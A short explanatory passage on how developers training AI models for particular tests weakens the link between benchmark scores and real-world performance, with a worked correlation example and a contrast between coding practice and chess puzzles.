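Some developers train for a particular test much more than others. If every developer's models got the same boost, their ranking would still be informative. But if the boosts vary as widely as the original scores did, and are unrelated both to those scores and to the outcome, the correlation between scores and outcome falls from 0.6 to 0.6/√2, or about 0.42, and even the top scores become less informative.

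Practicing for a test does less damage if the practice also improves the work. Practice at writing programs for a coding test, for instance, probably makes a model a better programmer, but there is much less reason to expect practice at chess puzzles to make it a better shopkeeper.
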